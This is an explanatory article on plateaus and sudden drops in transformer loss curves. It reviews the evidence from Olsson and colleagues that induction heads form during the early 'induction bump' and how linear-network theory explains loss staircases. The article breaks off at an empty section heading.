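# Step-like drops in transformer training loss and the evidence linking them to induction heads

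## Loss curves, plateaus and induction heads

A transformer is the type of neural network behind language models such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers train it on text, adjusting its weights (the numbers that determine its output) so that it gets better at predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word). The training loss measures how bad the predictions are, and a loss curve plots it against training time. The curve usually slopes down smoothly. Sometimes it plateaus, staying almost flat for a while, and then drops, falling much faster than before or afterwards. Several plateaus separated by drops form a loss staircase.

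Some researchers attribute a drop in loss to a new mechanism forming inside the network. Their best-known evidence concerns induction heads, small parts of a transformer that continue repeated text. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues reported in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) that induction heads appear in language models at the same time as an early drop in loss called the induction bump.

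### What a loss curve measures

At each position in a text, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. If the token that really comes next had probability p, the loss at that position is

loss = −ln p

and the unit is the nat. A probability of 1/2 gives a loss of 0.69 nats, and a probability of 1/10 gives 2.3. The models of Olsson and colleagues have a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens, so a model that spreads its probability evenly over all of them has a loss of 11.1 nats. Lowering the loss by x nats multiplies the probability of the right token by e^x.

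Each point on a loss curve is an average over many thousands of tokens, so whether an improvement is visible depends on both its size and how many tokens it affects. If a model learns to add, its loss on the answers to sums might fall by 5 nats. But if only one token in 10,000 is such an answer, the average falls by 0.0005 nats, which is too little to see on the plot. A gain of only 0.5 nats on a tenth of all tokens lowers the average by 0.05 nats, a hundred times as much. Olsson and colleagues use this reasoning when they treat a visible bump as a sign of a widespread change in the model's behaviour. A smooth curve, however, does not rule out abrupt changes on a small share of tokens.

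### Drops, spikes and the time axis

Loss curves also show spikes, which are easy to confuse with drops because a spike ends in a steep fall. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on training a family of open-source language models, defines a loss spike as a sharp, transient jump that interrupts a smoothly decaying curve. After a drop, by contrast, the loss stays at a new low. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), which describes the training of the Ling language models, distinguishes narrow spikes, which last a few steps and do little harm, from wide ones, which can reduce benchmark results to near chance.

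Training loss can spike without the network gaining a new ability. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) shows this in a model with two weights and the loss (w₁w₂ − 1)²/2. The minima lie along a curved valley whose walls are steep in some places and gentle in others. Where the walls are steep, each training step overshoots the valley floor. In one run the loss rises tenfold within two steps before the weights settle in a gentler part of the valley. It is not yet known whether spikes in large training runs have the same cause.

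The horizontal axis matters too. Many plots use a logarithmic time axis, on which every tenfold increase in training time takes up the same width. The slope on such a plot is

dL/d(ln t) = t · dL/dt

so the same improvement per step looks ten times as steep at step 10,000 as at step 1,000. A logarithmic axis can even produce a plateau. Take a loss that decays exponentially towards its floor, L = c + a·e^(−t/τ). On a linear axis it falls fastest at the very beginning, with no plateau first. On a logarithmic axis the same curve is flat while t is far below τ, falls when t is near τ, and flattens again, which is the shape of a step. It is a rather wide step: getting from 10% to 90% of the way down takes about a 22-fold increase in t.

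Olsson and colleagues used a linear axis for their small models and a logarithmic one in most plots of their larger models, so the shapes of the two sets of curves are not directly comparable. The bump appears in the small models on a linear axis, so logarithmic scaling cannot have caused it there.

The optimiser, the procedure that updates the weights, might also make larger updates during a drop, fitting ordinary learning into fewer steps. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023), a study of language models that fill in masked words, tested this by replacing training steps on the horizontal axis with the size of the weights, their distance from the starting point, and the length of the path they took, and found that the transition was still abrupt in each case.

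### How an induction head works

A transformer is a stack of layers. Each position in the text has a vector, which begins as an encoding of the token there, and every layer adds its output to that vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream and treats it as a communication channel, because a later layer can read what an earlier layer wrote.

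Attention heads are the components that move information between positions, and one layer contains several of them. A head turns the vector at the current position i into a query qᵢ, and turns the vector at each position j up to and including i into a key kⱼ and a value vⱼ. The attention from i to j is

aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ/√d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ·kₘ/√d)

where d is the length of the query and key vectors and the sum runs over all positions m up to i. These weights add up to one. The head averages the values with these weights, transforms the result and adds it to the residual stream at position i. Queries and keys thus determine where the head reads, and values determine what it copies. Most transformers also have blocks called MLPs that process each position separately, but induction can work without them.

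A circuit is a set of components that together carry out an identifiable computation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines it more formally as a subgraph of the model's computational graph, with components or features as nodes and information flow between them as edges. The induction circuit has two main nodes, a previous-token head in one layer and an induction head in a later one.

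Suppose each word in the text "Maria Lopez waved when Maria" is one token. At every position, the previous-token head attends to the previous token and writes that token's identity into the residual stream.

| Position | Token | Record left by the previous-token head |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Maria | none |
| 2 | Lopez | preceded by "Maria" |
| 3 | waved | preceded by "Lopez" |
| 4 | when | preceded by "waved" |
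| 5 | Maria | preceded by "when" |

The induction head then runs at position 5. It builds its query from the current token, "Maria", and its keys from the records in the right-hand column. The best match is at position 2, so most of the attention goes there. The value at position 2 encodes the token "Lopez" itself, and copying it raises the probability the model gives "Lopez" as the next word.

Each key thus carries information about the previous token, a shift that Elhage and colleagues call the central trick. When the current token has not occurred before, the head attends to a marker at the start of the text and does almost nothing. The rule works for any pair of tokens, including random ones, but it can also lead to wrong predictions. Olsson and colleagues found that models became worse during the bump at predicting the first "Mrs Potter" in the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*, because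 both earlier instances of "Mrs" were followed by "Dursley".

The simple rule above accounts for most, but not all, of what the induction head contributes in two-layer models without MLPs. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research tested this in a comment published with the 2022 paper. He replaced each head's attention with an idealised version and measured how much of the increase in loss from removing the head this reversed. For the previous-token head, attending only to the token one place back reversed 99%. For the induction head, the simple rule reversed about 65%, and also allowing matches on two consecutive tokens added another 10%. Olsson and colleagues also saw evidence of a different mechanism for the same behaviour in OpenAI's GPT-2, where an earlier head passes on the position of the previous copy and the induction head attends one place after it.

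### Why one layer is not enough

In an ordinary one-layer model, every head reads the residual stream before any other head has written to it. The key at "Lopez" can therefore encode the word and its position, but not that "Maria" came before it, so the head cannot match on the preceding word.

Elhage and colleagues analyzed one-layer models and found that their heads store skip-trigrams instead, rules of the form "if A appeared earlier and the current token is B, then C is more likely". Many of these rules copy an earlier token to places where the training text makes it a plausible next token. A one-layer model might therefore predict "Lopez" after "Maria" if Lopez is a common surname for Marias, but it cannot easily use the fact that this particular Maria is a Lopez. The rules also interfere with one another. A head that promotes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also promote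 "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind".

In *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) prove that a one-layer transformer must grow in proportion to the length of the input to solve the task. They consider an input made of k pairs, each a marker followed by a bit, and then a final symbol that matches exactly one of the markers. The correct output is the bit after the matching marker. Suppose Alice knows the bits and Bob knows which marker matches. In a one-layer model, each head's output at the last position is a ratio of two sums over the earlier tokens, and Alice's tokens and Bob's tokens enter those sums separately. Alice can therefore send Bob her part of the sums, and Bob can work out the model's answer. Her message takes roughly h·m·p bits, where h is the number of heads, m the dimension of the vectors and p the number of bits of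 precision. But Alice has to send at least k bits for Bob to be able to recover any one of k arbitrary bits, so h·m·p must grow in proportion to k, and hence to the length of the input.

With two layers, the number of heads and the dimension can stay fixed as the input gets longer, and only the precision has to grow, logarithmically with the input length. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) extends this two-layer result by showing that two layers with one head each can represent induction that matches the last k tokens, for any k. Both results concern what a model can represent, not what training will find. The lower bound applies only to one-layer models that are right on every input of a given length, so a large one-layer model could still have partial success on ordinary text.

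### Measuring induction and in-context learning

To find induction heads in a trained model, Olsson and colleagues generate 25 random tokens and repeat the sequence four times. Because the tokens are random, knowing which words usually go together doesn't help predict them. At the second appearance of the seventh token, for example, an induction head should attend to the eighth token of the first block. The prefix-matching score is the average share of a head's attention that goes to such targets, so it runs from 0 to 1.

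The prefix-matching score covers only half of the definition, since an induction head must also raise the probability of the token it attends to. The 2022 paper measures copying separately, and some heads in its larger models score well on prefix matching but negatively on copying. A high prefix-matching score on its own is therefore good evidence of where a head attends, but weaker evidence that it copies.

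In-context learning, the ability that induction heads are supposed to explain, has two meanings in the literature. One is that the model predicts better as it sees more of a text. The token-loss difference measures this as the loss at the 50th token minus the loss at the 500th. If those losses are 3.0 and 2.6 nats, the difference is 0.4 nats, and the model gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability at the later position (as a geometric mean). Olsson and colleagues reverse the subtraction in their "in-context learning score", so a more negative score means more learning. They chose the two positions somewhat arbitrarily and found that other choices did not change their conclusions. Because the measure is a difference, it does not change when a model's loss falls by the same amount at both positions.

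The other meaning is few-shot in-context learning, in which the model sees a few worked examples in its prompt, such as English words with their French translations, and then completes the next one correctly without any change to its weights. It is usually measured by accuracy on the task. A model that only learned to repeat names would improve on the token-loss difference but might still be unable to translate anything. Few-shot learning may also rely on other components, such as function-vector heads, whose output encodes which task the examples demonstrate.

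### The account under test

Recent surveys still give the simple version of this account. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes induction heads as emerging very suddenly, in a phase transition visible as a sharp drop in error rates. In this field, "phase transition" means an abrupt change in behaviour or internal structure during training, which is not necessarily what it means in physics. The broader account based on this example combines three claims, each of which could be true without the next.

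1. Drops coincide with circuits forming. Testing this requires a curve of the loss and a curve of some internal measure, such as the prefix-matching score, from the same training run and with enough saved checkpoints to compare their timing. A flat loss does not mean that nothing is happening. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, points out that long plateaus can hide slow progress in attention patterns, so the start of a circuit's formation may come well before the drop.

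2. The circuit causes the drop. Timing cannot settle this. The most direct test is to interfere with training, by blocking the circuit or making it easier to form, and to see whether the drop disappears or moves. Researchers more often use ablation, which means removing or neutralising a component and measuring what the model can no longer do. Ablation can establish that a model relies on a head, but not that the loss would have stayed flat if that head had never formed.

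3. Training as a whole is a sequence of such events. One well-explained bump is thin support for this. Olsson and colleagues do suggest that if circuits explain what networks compute, then changes in circuits should in some way explain how networks learn. But the bump is the only such irregularity they report in the general shape of their loss curves, so the smooth remainder would have to consist of many small drops that the average blurs together.

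There are three main alternatives to this account. First, the circuit and the drop could share a cause. Olsson and colleagues raise the possibility that the bump marks the point where a model first learns to combine layers through the residual stream, which would make induction heads and other mechanisms possible at the same time. Second, plateaus and drops could be a property of optimisation. In *Exact Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Transformers* (2025), a simplified transformer learns different parts of its task on widely separated timescales. Networks can also stay for a long time near saddle points, where the gradient vanishes although some direction still leads downhill. Third, clear steps might appear only in simplified tasks, where there are few things to learn, and disappear in natural text, which requires a mixture of skills.

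## The early bump in language-model training found by Olsson et al.

Chris Olah of Anthropic first noticed the induction bump in the loss curve of a two-layer model. Olsson and colleagues then looked for it in 34 transformers, recording each model's loss, token-loss difference and attention-head behaviour throughout training. They argue that induction heads might be the mechanism behind most in-context learning in models of any size, and the bump interests them because it marks when that ability appears. The cause of the drop in loss is a slightly different question, and some of their evidence bears more on one question than the other.

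### The models and the measurements

The study uses four series of models. The first two consist of small models with one to six layers and 12 attention heads per layer. One of these series is attention-only, which makes it easier to analyse mathematically, and the other also has MLPs. The third is a full-scale series that runs from a 4-layer model with 13 million parameters to a 40-layer model with 13 billion. The fourth tests a modified architecture, the smeared key, in models of one and two layers.

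The team trained each model only once, so the study does not show how much the timing or size of the bump varies between runs of the same model. Models that shared a dataset also saw the same examples in the same order, so a particular stretch of text might have triggered the change. To check this, the team trained another set of small models on books alone, and the change developed in the same way.

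The time resolution is much finer for the small models than for the full-scale ones. The small models trained on about 10 billion tokens, and the team saved 200 snapshots of each, about one every 50 million tokens. The full-scale models have only 14 or 15 snapshots each, nearly all at twice the step number of the one before. In the four smaller full-scale models, three successive snapshots fall at about 2.1, 4.3 and 8.6 billion tokens, so a change that looks sudden on those curves could have taken a few billion tokens.

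At every snapshot, the team measured the loss on the same 10,000 passages of 512 tokens and scored the heads for prefix matching, copying and attention to the previous token. In the small models, they also ablated the heads one at a time, for a total of more than 50,000 ablations.

### A single bend in the curve

The token-loss difference stays below 0.15 nats until about 2.5 billion tokens into training. It reaches roughly 0.4 nats by 5 billion tokens and stays there for the rest of training. The correct token's probability at the later position is therefore at most 1.16 times its probability at the earlier position before the change, and about 1.5 times afterward. For large models, the whole change happens within roughly the first 1–2% of training.

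Olsson and colleagues also plotted how fast the loss falls with position in the text, using every position up to 512. Early in training, the loss largely stops falling after about the 50th token. After the change, it keeps falling beyond that point.

In the same window, induction heads also form, as measured by prefix-matching scores, the loss curve bends, and the model's predictions start to change in a different direction, which the next part explains. None of this happens in the ordinary one-layer model. In the small series, the deeper models' loss curves first diverge from the one-layer model's in this window.

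The bend in the loss curve is modest. A typical loss curve is convex, meaning that it keeps getting flatter. During the bump it becomes steeper again for a while, and Olsson and colleagues report that this is the only stretch of training where the curve is not convex. The loss is already falling before the bump and continues to fall afterwards, so there is no real plateau before the drop. There is also no second drop anywhere in the study, so the loss does not form a staircase.

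The curves contain two smaller irregularities. The six-layer model with MLPs has a loss spike, which the team could not explain. All the small models show a slight deviation at about 5 billion tokens, when the team reduced the weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero.

### Which predictions changed

An average loss can fall for many reasons. To see what lay behind the bump, Olsson and colleagues picked one token from each of the 10,000 passages and recorded the loss on each of these tokens separately. Every snapshot of every model thus becomes a list of 10,000 numbers,

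ℓ = (ℓ₁, ℓ₂, …, ℓ₁₀₀₀₀)

Two models with the same average loss can have very different lists if, for example, one is better at predicting names and the other at predicting punctuation.

A space with 10,000 dimensions is impossible to visualize directly, so Olsson et al. used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the lists differ most. Plotting the first two directions shows each model's training as a path in two dimensions. The 12 small models, with 200 snapshots each, give 2,400 points.

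The paths of all models with more than one layer turn sharply during the window, while the one-layer model's path does not. This turn is more informative than the bend in the loss curve because it means that the mix of tokens on which a model is improving has changed. Faster learning alone would only move the model more quickly along the same path. However, the map shows only two dimensions, and the models also move in others.

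The opening paragraph of *Harry Potter* illustrates the new direction. The team compared the model's loss on each token of the paragraph at the start and end of the window. Most of the changes were on tokens that had appeared earlier in the paragraph. "The Dursleys" occurs several times and takes up four tokens, and the model became much better at predicting the last one, "leys". It became worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter".

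The mistake is the more telling of the two examples. A model that had merely memorised how "Dursleys" is spelled would also have improved on "leys". It would have had no reason to get worse at "Mrs Potter", whereas a model that has begun to copy from earlier in the text would make exactly this error. The team treat the passage as an anecdote, and rely for systematic evidence on a comparison between the change during the window and the effect of removing a head. They first compute the direction of the change,

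u = (ℓ_end − ℓ_start) / |ℓ_end − ℓ_start|

and then, for each head, the product

u · (ℓ_without head − ℓ_with head)

The result is negative for induction heads, which means that removing one partly undoes what the model learned in the window. This measurement connects the heads to the drop in the loss more directly than any other in the study, because it covers the whole change in the model's predictions and not just the token-loss difference.

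### Six arguments and their grades

Olsson and colleagues make six arguments and grade each one separately for two claims, that induction heads contribute some in-context learning and that they contribute most of it. In each cell of the table, the first grade is for "some" and the second is for "most". A dash means that they gave no grade.

| Argument | Small, attention-only | Small, with MLPs | Large |
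|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Induction heads and in-context learning appear together | medium / medium | medium / medium | medium / medium |
| 2. Changing the architecture shifts both | medium / medium | medium / medium | weak / weak |
| 3. Ablating induction heads reduces in-context learning | strong / strong | strong / medium | – / – |
| 4. Some induction heads also do abstract tasks | – / – | – / – | plausibility / plausibility |
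| 5. The known mechanism should produce in-context learning | strong / weak | strong / – | medium / – |
| 6. Large models resemble small ones | – / – | – / – | analogy / analogy |
| Overall | strong / strong | strong / medium | medium / medium |

Both the grades and the type of evidence get weaker towards the right. For small models, the overall grades rest on causal evidence. For large models, the claim that induction heads account for most in-context learning rests on correlation. All the grades are about in-context learning, and Olsson et al. did not grade the claim that induction heads cause the bump in the loss.

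The first argument is that the two changes happen at the same time, as described above. Two such sharp changes are very unlikely to coincide by chance in so many models, so they are almost certainly connected in some way. More than 75% of the final token-loss difference forms in this window, and Olsson and colleagues remark that one might naively attribute that share to induction heads. But the timing alone cannot show which change, if either, caused the other.

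### Making induction possible in one layer

The second argument comes from an intervention. An ordinary one-layer model cannot easily form induction heads, because the key at each position contains no information about the token before it. Olsson and colleagues removed this obstacle by mixing each key with the previous one:

k_j ← σ(α)·k_j + (1 − σ(α))·k_{j−1}

Here k_j is the key at position j, and α is a number that the model learns separately for each head. The function σ turns α into a value between 0 and 1. The head works as usual when σ(α) = 1 and uses only the previous position's key when σ(α) = 0. The first token keeps its ordinary key. The modification adds 12 trainable numbers to a one-layer model with 12 heads.

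In the text "Maria Lopez waved when Maria", the smeared key at "Lopez" contains the key of "Maria". A head whose query at the second "Maria" matches the key of "Maria" will therefore attend to "Lopez". The modification doesn't change the values, so the head still copies "Lopez" from that position. One head can now do what otherwise takes a previous-token head in one layer and an induction head in the next.

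With smeared keys, the one-layer model went through the same change as deeper models, and the two-layer model went through it earlier than an ordinary two-layer model. Olsson et al. had predicted that if induction heads were only one of several major causes, part of the improvement would come early and the rest at the usual time. They found that the whole improvement came earlier.

This experiment is the study's best evidence that the induction circuit causes the change. Olsson et al. altered how easily the circuit could form, kept the rest of the training the same, and saw the change appear where it had been absent. The result also suggests that the change is delayed in ordinary models partly because a previous-token head must form first.

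The experiment has two weaknesses. First, smeared keys give a head access to pairs of neighbouring tokens, which could help with things other than induction. For instance, a head could learn that a certain phrase earlier in the text makes some word more likely, which a head that sees only single tokens cannot do. Second, the team tried the modification only in models with one and two layers. They conclude that induction heads are the minimal mechanism for a large increase in in-context learning, and accept that other mechanisms may also contribute in larger models.

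### Removing heads from trained models

For the third argument, the team removed heads from finished snapshots. Removing a head normally has side effects, since its output can affect where later heads attend. Olsson and colleagues avoided some of these side effects by running the model twice. In the first run, they recorded where every head attended. In the second, they set one head's output to zero and forced all the other heads to attend to the same places as before. The result shows what the head contributes to the content of the prediction, but not what it contributes by changing where other heads attend.

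A previous-token head contributes to induction by influencing where the induction head attends, and the ablation procedure preserves that influence. The ablations therefore attribute the effect to the induction head, although the circuit needs both heads.

In small attention-only models, removing the induction heads eliminates almost all of the token-loss difference, from the start of the change until the end of training. This conclusion is unusually firm because these models are so simple. Apart from a rescaling step, an attention-only model's output is the sum of one contribution from each head and one that depends only on the current token. The current token alone contains no information about the earlier text, so all in-context learning has to come from the heads. With the attention fixed, removing a head amounts to taking its terms out of the sum.

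For most other heads, removal has the opposite effect and increases the token-loss difference. Olsson et al. explain this by suggesting that a model can predict some tokens either from general knowledge or from the earlier text. Damaging its general knowledge leaves more for the earlier text to contribute, so the difference increases even though the model is worse overall.

MLPs make the ablation results harder to interpret because they combine the outputs of several heads non-linearly. Removing an unimportant head might still push an MLP outside its normal range and spoil its output. An MLP might also use two heads but work fairly well with either one, so removing them one at a time would make both seem unimportant. For models with MLPs, Olsson et al. call the ablations only suggestive evidence that induction heads are the main mechanism.

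A few results did not fit. In the six-layer model with MLPs, one induction head affected the token-loss difference in the opposite direction from the others. In the second half of training, the six-layer attention-only model developed a head that is not an induction head, yet removing it had an effect much like reversing the change.

There are no ablations for the full-scale models because running them would have taken too much compute. The number of heads grows roughly as N^0.33, where N is the number of parameters, and the compute needed to test one head grows as N, so the compute needed to ablate every head grows as about N^1.33. The 13-billion-parameter model would therefore have needed about 2,000 times as much compute as the 42-million-parameter one.

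### From small models to large ones

The remaining three arguments address this gap. The fourth consists of examples from the 40-layer model, where Olsson and colleagues found heads that meet the definition of an induction head on random tokens and also do something more abstract on meaningful text. One of them helps with translation. When a sentence appears in English and then in French or German, the head attends to the English word whose translation should come next, even where the word order differs.

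Another head matches patterns. The team gave the model lines such as "June grape: 1" and "blue pear: 3", in which the number depends on whether the first word is a month or a colour and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. At the colon, the head puts about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the same type, compared with about 25% if it spread its attention evenly over the lines.

These examples show that literal copying and more abstract matching can occur in the same head. The team selected the examples, so they do not show how common such heads are. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) later treated the two abilities as partly separate. It distinguishes token induction heads from concept induction heads and follows each group through the training of two models with about 7 billion parameters.

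The fifth argument is based on how induction heads work. An induction head finds a similar case earlier in the text and copies what came next. Longer text is more likely to contain such a case, so the head should help more at position 500 than at position 50. In a two-layer attention-only model, the team can identify this mechanism from the weights without running the model. The only alternative explanation they see there is a simpler type of head that copies earlier tokens without matching what preceded them. One-layer models also have such heads, but the token-loss difference in those models stays small. The argument makes it very likely that induction heads contribute something in any model that has them, but it does not show how much.

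The sixth argument is continuity between small and large models. Both go through the change at a similar point, with similar token-loss differences before and after it, and follow similar paths on the map of predictions. Olsson and colleagues would expect at least one of their measurements to differ if large models used a different mechanism.

Olsson et al.'s appendix shows some differences between the small and full-scale models. In the small attention-only models, the induction heads are in the last layer, while in the 24- and 40-layer models most of them are in the first half of the network, with many layers left to process their output. The prefix-matching and copying scores also separate the heads less cleanly in the full-scale models. Neither difference refutes the argument, but the small and full-scale models resemble each other less than they appear to in the main curves.

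Later tests support some of this caution. In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) note that Yin and Steinhardt attribute few-shot learning to function-vector heads rather than induction heads.

### Could both have a common cause?

Olsson and colleagues worried most about one alternative explanation, the shared cause mentioned earlier, in which the bump marks the point where the model learns to combine layers in general. Induction heads might then be only the easiest to recognise of many new mechanisms. Large models have more heads and could contain more such mechanisms, so the others together might matter more than induction.

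The smeared-key experiment counts against this for small models. A one-layer model shows the change once smeared keys make induction possible within a single layer, so learning to combine attention layers cannot be necessary for it. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) followed a two-layer attention-only model through training. That model also formed previous-token heads first and induction heads afterwards, and the token-loss difference changed with the induction heads. On a small artificial task, *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) found that the induction head still formed, slightly sooner, when other parts of the model could not develop.

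In larger models the objection is harder to dismiss, because other kinds of attention head form at about the same time. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) studied Pythia, a family of open models with public checkpoints. In most of the models, induction heads appeared soon after 2 billion tokens, in line with the 2022 result. Successor heads, which raise the probability of "Friday" after "Thursday", emerged in a similar period, as did copy-suppression heads, which make the model less likely to repeat a word. Name-mover heads, which copy the right name from earlier in a sentence, emerged between 2 and 8 billion tokens.

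A common cause would produce roughly this pattern. The same pattern would appear if the various heads happened to take similar amounts of training to learn, or if some of them depended on induction heads. From step 1,000 onwards, the checkpoints are 2.1 billion tokens apart, which is too far apart to distinguish between these possibilities.

The part of the model that turns its final vector into probabilities for each token is also changing. He, Shen and colleagues (2026) found in *Learning to Read Out* that this output matrix reorganises in Pythia between about steps 512 and 1,600, or roughly 1.1 to 3.4 billion tokens. Before the reorganisation is complete, a model's internal vectors can contain information that its predictions do not yet reflect, such as whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural.

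All measures based on the loss, including the token-loss difference, depend on the output matrix. The prefix-matching score does not, because it measures only where a head attends. So the appearance of induction heads is not an artifact of the output matrix, but the matrix might influence when their effect on the loss becomes visible. He and colleagues did not measure induction heads, and nobody has yet shown that the development of the output matrix is connected to that of induction heads.

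### The training schedule

In the main text, Olsson and colleagues reject the more mundane possibility that their own settings caused the bump. They say the window does not coincide with any scheduled change in learning rate, warm-up or weight decay. The learning rate determines how far the weights move at each step, and warm-up is the period at the start of training when that rate gradually rises to its full value.

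The details in the appendix do not quite support this. Warm-up lasted for the first 1.5 billion tokens, and the change in the small models occurred at about 1 to 3 billion tokens, earlier than the 2.5 to 5 billion given in the main text. Warm-up therefore ended during the change, and Olsson et al. acknowledge the overlap in the appendix. The reduction in weight decay, at about 5 billion tokens, came too late to matter for the small models.

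A rising learning rate is unlikely to explain the whole bump, although it could make the loss fall faster for a while. The one-layer models had the same schedule but no bump, and giving a one-layer model smeared keys was enough to produce the change without altering the schedule. Faster learning alone also would not account for the turn in the models' predictions or the new errors on names like "Mrs Potter".

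The schedule could still have affected the timing. Perhaps the heads could not form until the steps were large enough, and a shorter warm-up would have made the bump appear earlier. Training the same two-layer model with several warm-up lengths would test this, but the 2022 study does not include that experiment.

Some later evidence suggests that the abrupt formation of induction heads does not depend on warm-up. Aoyama and colleagues limited warm-up to the first 1% of training, compared with about 15% in the small models of 2022, and the heads still formed abruptly. With batches of 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens, warm-up ended after about 600 updates, while the heads began forming at around update 2,800, according to a formula fitted to their results. They tracked the heads but not the bump in the loss.

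### Why the token-loss difference stays constant

After the window, the token-loss difference is about 0.4 nats in practically every model with more than one layer. It barely depends on whether the model has two layers or 40, or on whether training has just passed the bump or is nearly over. Olsson and colleagues list this among the results they cannot explain. When they instead compared various points in the text with its last token, the difference still varied only slightly between models. For some choices, it was even slightly larger in small models.

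Large models predict text better than small ones at every position, but they gain most of their advantage within the first ten tokens, probably in part because they have learned more about the world and can predict from less context. After that, their loss falls by about the same amount as a small model's.

The same 0.4 nats may well be harder to gain for a large model. Suppose a small model's loss falls from 3.0 nats at the 50th token to 2.6 at the 500th, and a large model's from 2.0 to 1.6. The small model has removed 13% of its remaining loss and the large one 20%, after the large one had already made the easy improvements. It would be odd if larger models' greater ability exactly offset the greater difficulty. Olsson and colleagues suggest there may be little overlap between what a model can learn from the earlier text and what it can learn in other ways. One example would be the name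 of an invented character, which a model has to find in the text however much it knows.

A model can keep changing while the difference in loss between the two positions stays constant. New mechanisms could replace induction heads, or add to them, without changing this difference as long as the loss fell equally at both positions. Similarly, a two-layer model and a 13-billion-parameter model could reach 0.4 nats by different means. Olsson and colleagues therefore consider their case stronger for the moment of the bump than for the end of training.

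## Simple networks whose loss staircase can be calculated

A language model is too complicated for anyone to calculate its loss curve in advance, so researchers have to use experiments to find the cause of the induction bump. For some much simpler networks, they can derive the whole curve from the equations of gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the weights a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. These curves can have long plateaus and sudden drops even though the data and training settings stay the same.

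### How two weights produce a plateau

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, derived such curves for linear networks, whose layers only multiply their inputs by weights and add up the results. The smallest version has one input, one hidden unit and one output. The first weight, a, multiplies the input, and the second weight, b, multiplies the result, so the network as a whole multiplies its input by u = ab. If the correct multiplier is s, the loss is

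L = ½(s − u)²

With very small steps, gradient descent changes the weights at the rates

da/dt = b(s − ab)

db/dt = a(s − ab)

Each weight changes at a rate proportional to the other one. When both are close to zero, neither can grow quickly, even though the error is large. If the weights start out equal, they stay equal, and the product changes at the rate

du/dt = a·db/dt + b·da/dt = (a² + b²)(s − u) = 2u(s − u)

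While u is tiny, this is roughly du/dt = 2su, which is exponential growth. Once u gets close to s, the factor s − u shrinks and the growth stops. The full solution is an S-curve,

u(t) = s·e^(2st) / (e^(2st) − 1 + s/u₀)

where u₀ is the starting value of u. The curve reaches half of s at about

t = ln(s/u₀) / (2s)

A stronger relationship between input and output (a larger s) therefore takes less time to learn. The starting value u₀ matters less because it appears only inside the logarithm. Making it a thousand times smaller delays the drop by about 3.5/s.

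A network with a single weight w has no such delay, because its weight changes at the rate dw/dt = s − w, which is fastest at the start. The plateau comes only from multiplying two small weights together.

The weights do not change abruptly when the loss drops. If s = 1 and u₀ = 0.000001, u grows tenfold about every 1.15 units of time from the start, but the first five of these increases only bring it to about 0.1 and barely change the loss. Barez and colleagues likewise say that a sharp transition in a neural network's loss does not imply an abrupt change in any individual component.

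### Three strengths and three drops

A larger linear network learns many relationships at once. Saxe and colleagues use singular value decomposition to split the relationship between inputs and outputs into independent patterns, each with its own strength s. If the inputs are uncorrelated and the starting weights keep the patterns separate, each pattern follows the equation above without affecting the others.

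Suppose there are three patterns with strengths 4, 2 and 1. When the network has learned almost nothing, the loss is ½(16 + 4 + 1) = 10.5. Learning the first pattern lowers the loss by 8, the second by 2 and the third by 0.5. The table shows when each pattern is half learned for two starting values.

| Strength | Time if u₀ = 0.000001 | Loss before and after the drop | Time if u₀ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
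| 4 | 1.9 | 10.5 → 2.5 | 0.46 |
| 2 | 3.6 | 2.5 → 0.5 | 0.74 |
| 1 | 6.9 | 0.5 → 0 | 1.10 |

With the tiny starting value, the loss falls in clear steps. It stays almost flat until about time 1.5, from 2.0 to 2.9, and from 3.8 to 5.4. Each drop is short compared with the time elapsed before it. The part of the loss due to the strongest pattern falls from 90% to 10% of its initial size in 0.46 units of time.

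With u₀ = 0.1, the individual drops are just as steep, but they all begin almost immediately and overlap. The loss falls from 9.8 to 2.7 by time 0.5 and to 0.3 by time 1, with no plateau at 2.5 or 0.5. The network still learns the same three patterns in the same order, so a smooth curve does not mean that it learned everything at once. Having many patterns with similar strengths can also blur the steps.

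Saxe and colleagues compared their formula with simulations of networks that started from small random weights. The networks trained on 32 items with 1,000 features each, generated by a branching process so that items on nearby branches shared more features. The formula closely matched a linear network. It also matched a network with a non-linear (tanh) hidden layer, though they warned that this match was likely to depend on the problem.

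### Moving from one saddle point to the next

In the two-weight network, the gradient is zero when a = b = 0. If both weights move away from zero by the same amount x, the loss becomes ½(s − x²)², which is lower. If they move in opposite directions, it becomes ½(s + x²)², which is higher. So a = b = 0 is a saddle point. Gradient descent is slow near a saddle because the gradient there is small.

The network with three patterns starts near a saddle where it has learned nothing. The first drop takes it close to another saddle, where it has fitted the pattern of strength 4 but the weights for the other two are still tiny. After the second drop, only the weakest pattern is left to fit. The loss plateaus while the network is near a saddle and drops when it moves to the next one. Researchers call this saddle-to-saddle dynamics.

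*Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep Linear Networks* (Jacot, Ged and colleagues, 2021) conjectured that linear networks of any depth train this way if their initial weights are small enough. At each new saddle, the network's input-output map has a higher rank, so it uses more independent directions. Jacot and colleagues proved this only for the path between the first two saddles and supported the rest with numerical experiments. They also found that very wide networks with larger initial weights start close to a solution and far from any saddle. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Diagonal Linear Networks* (2023) set out to describe every saddle and the time of every jump, but for an even simpler type of network.

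### When one step makes the next one possible

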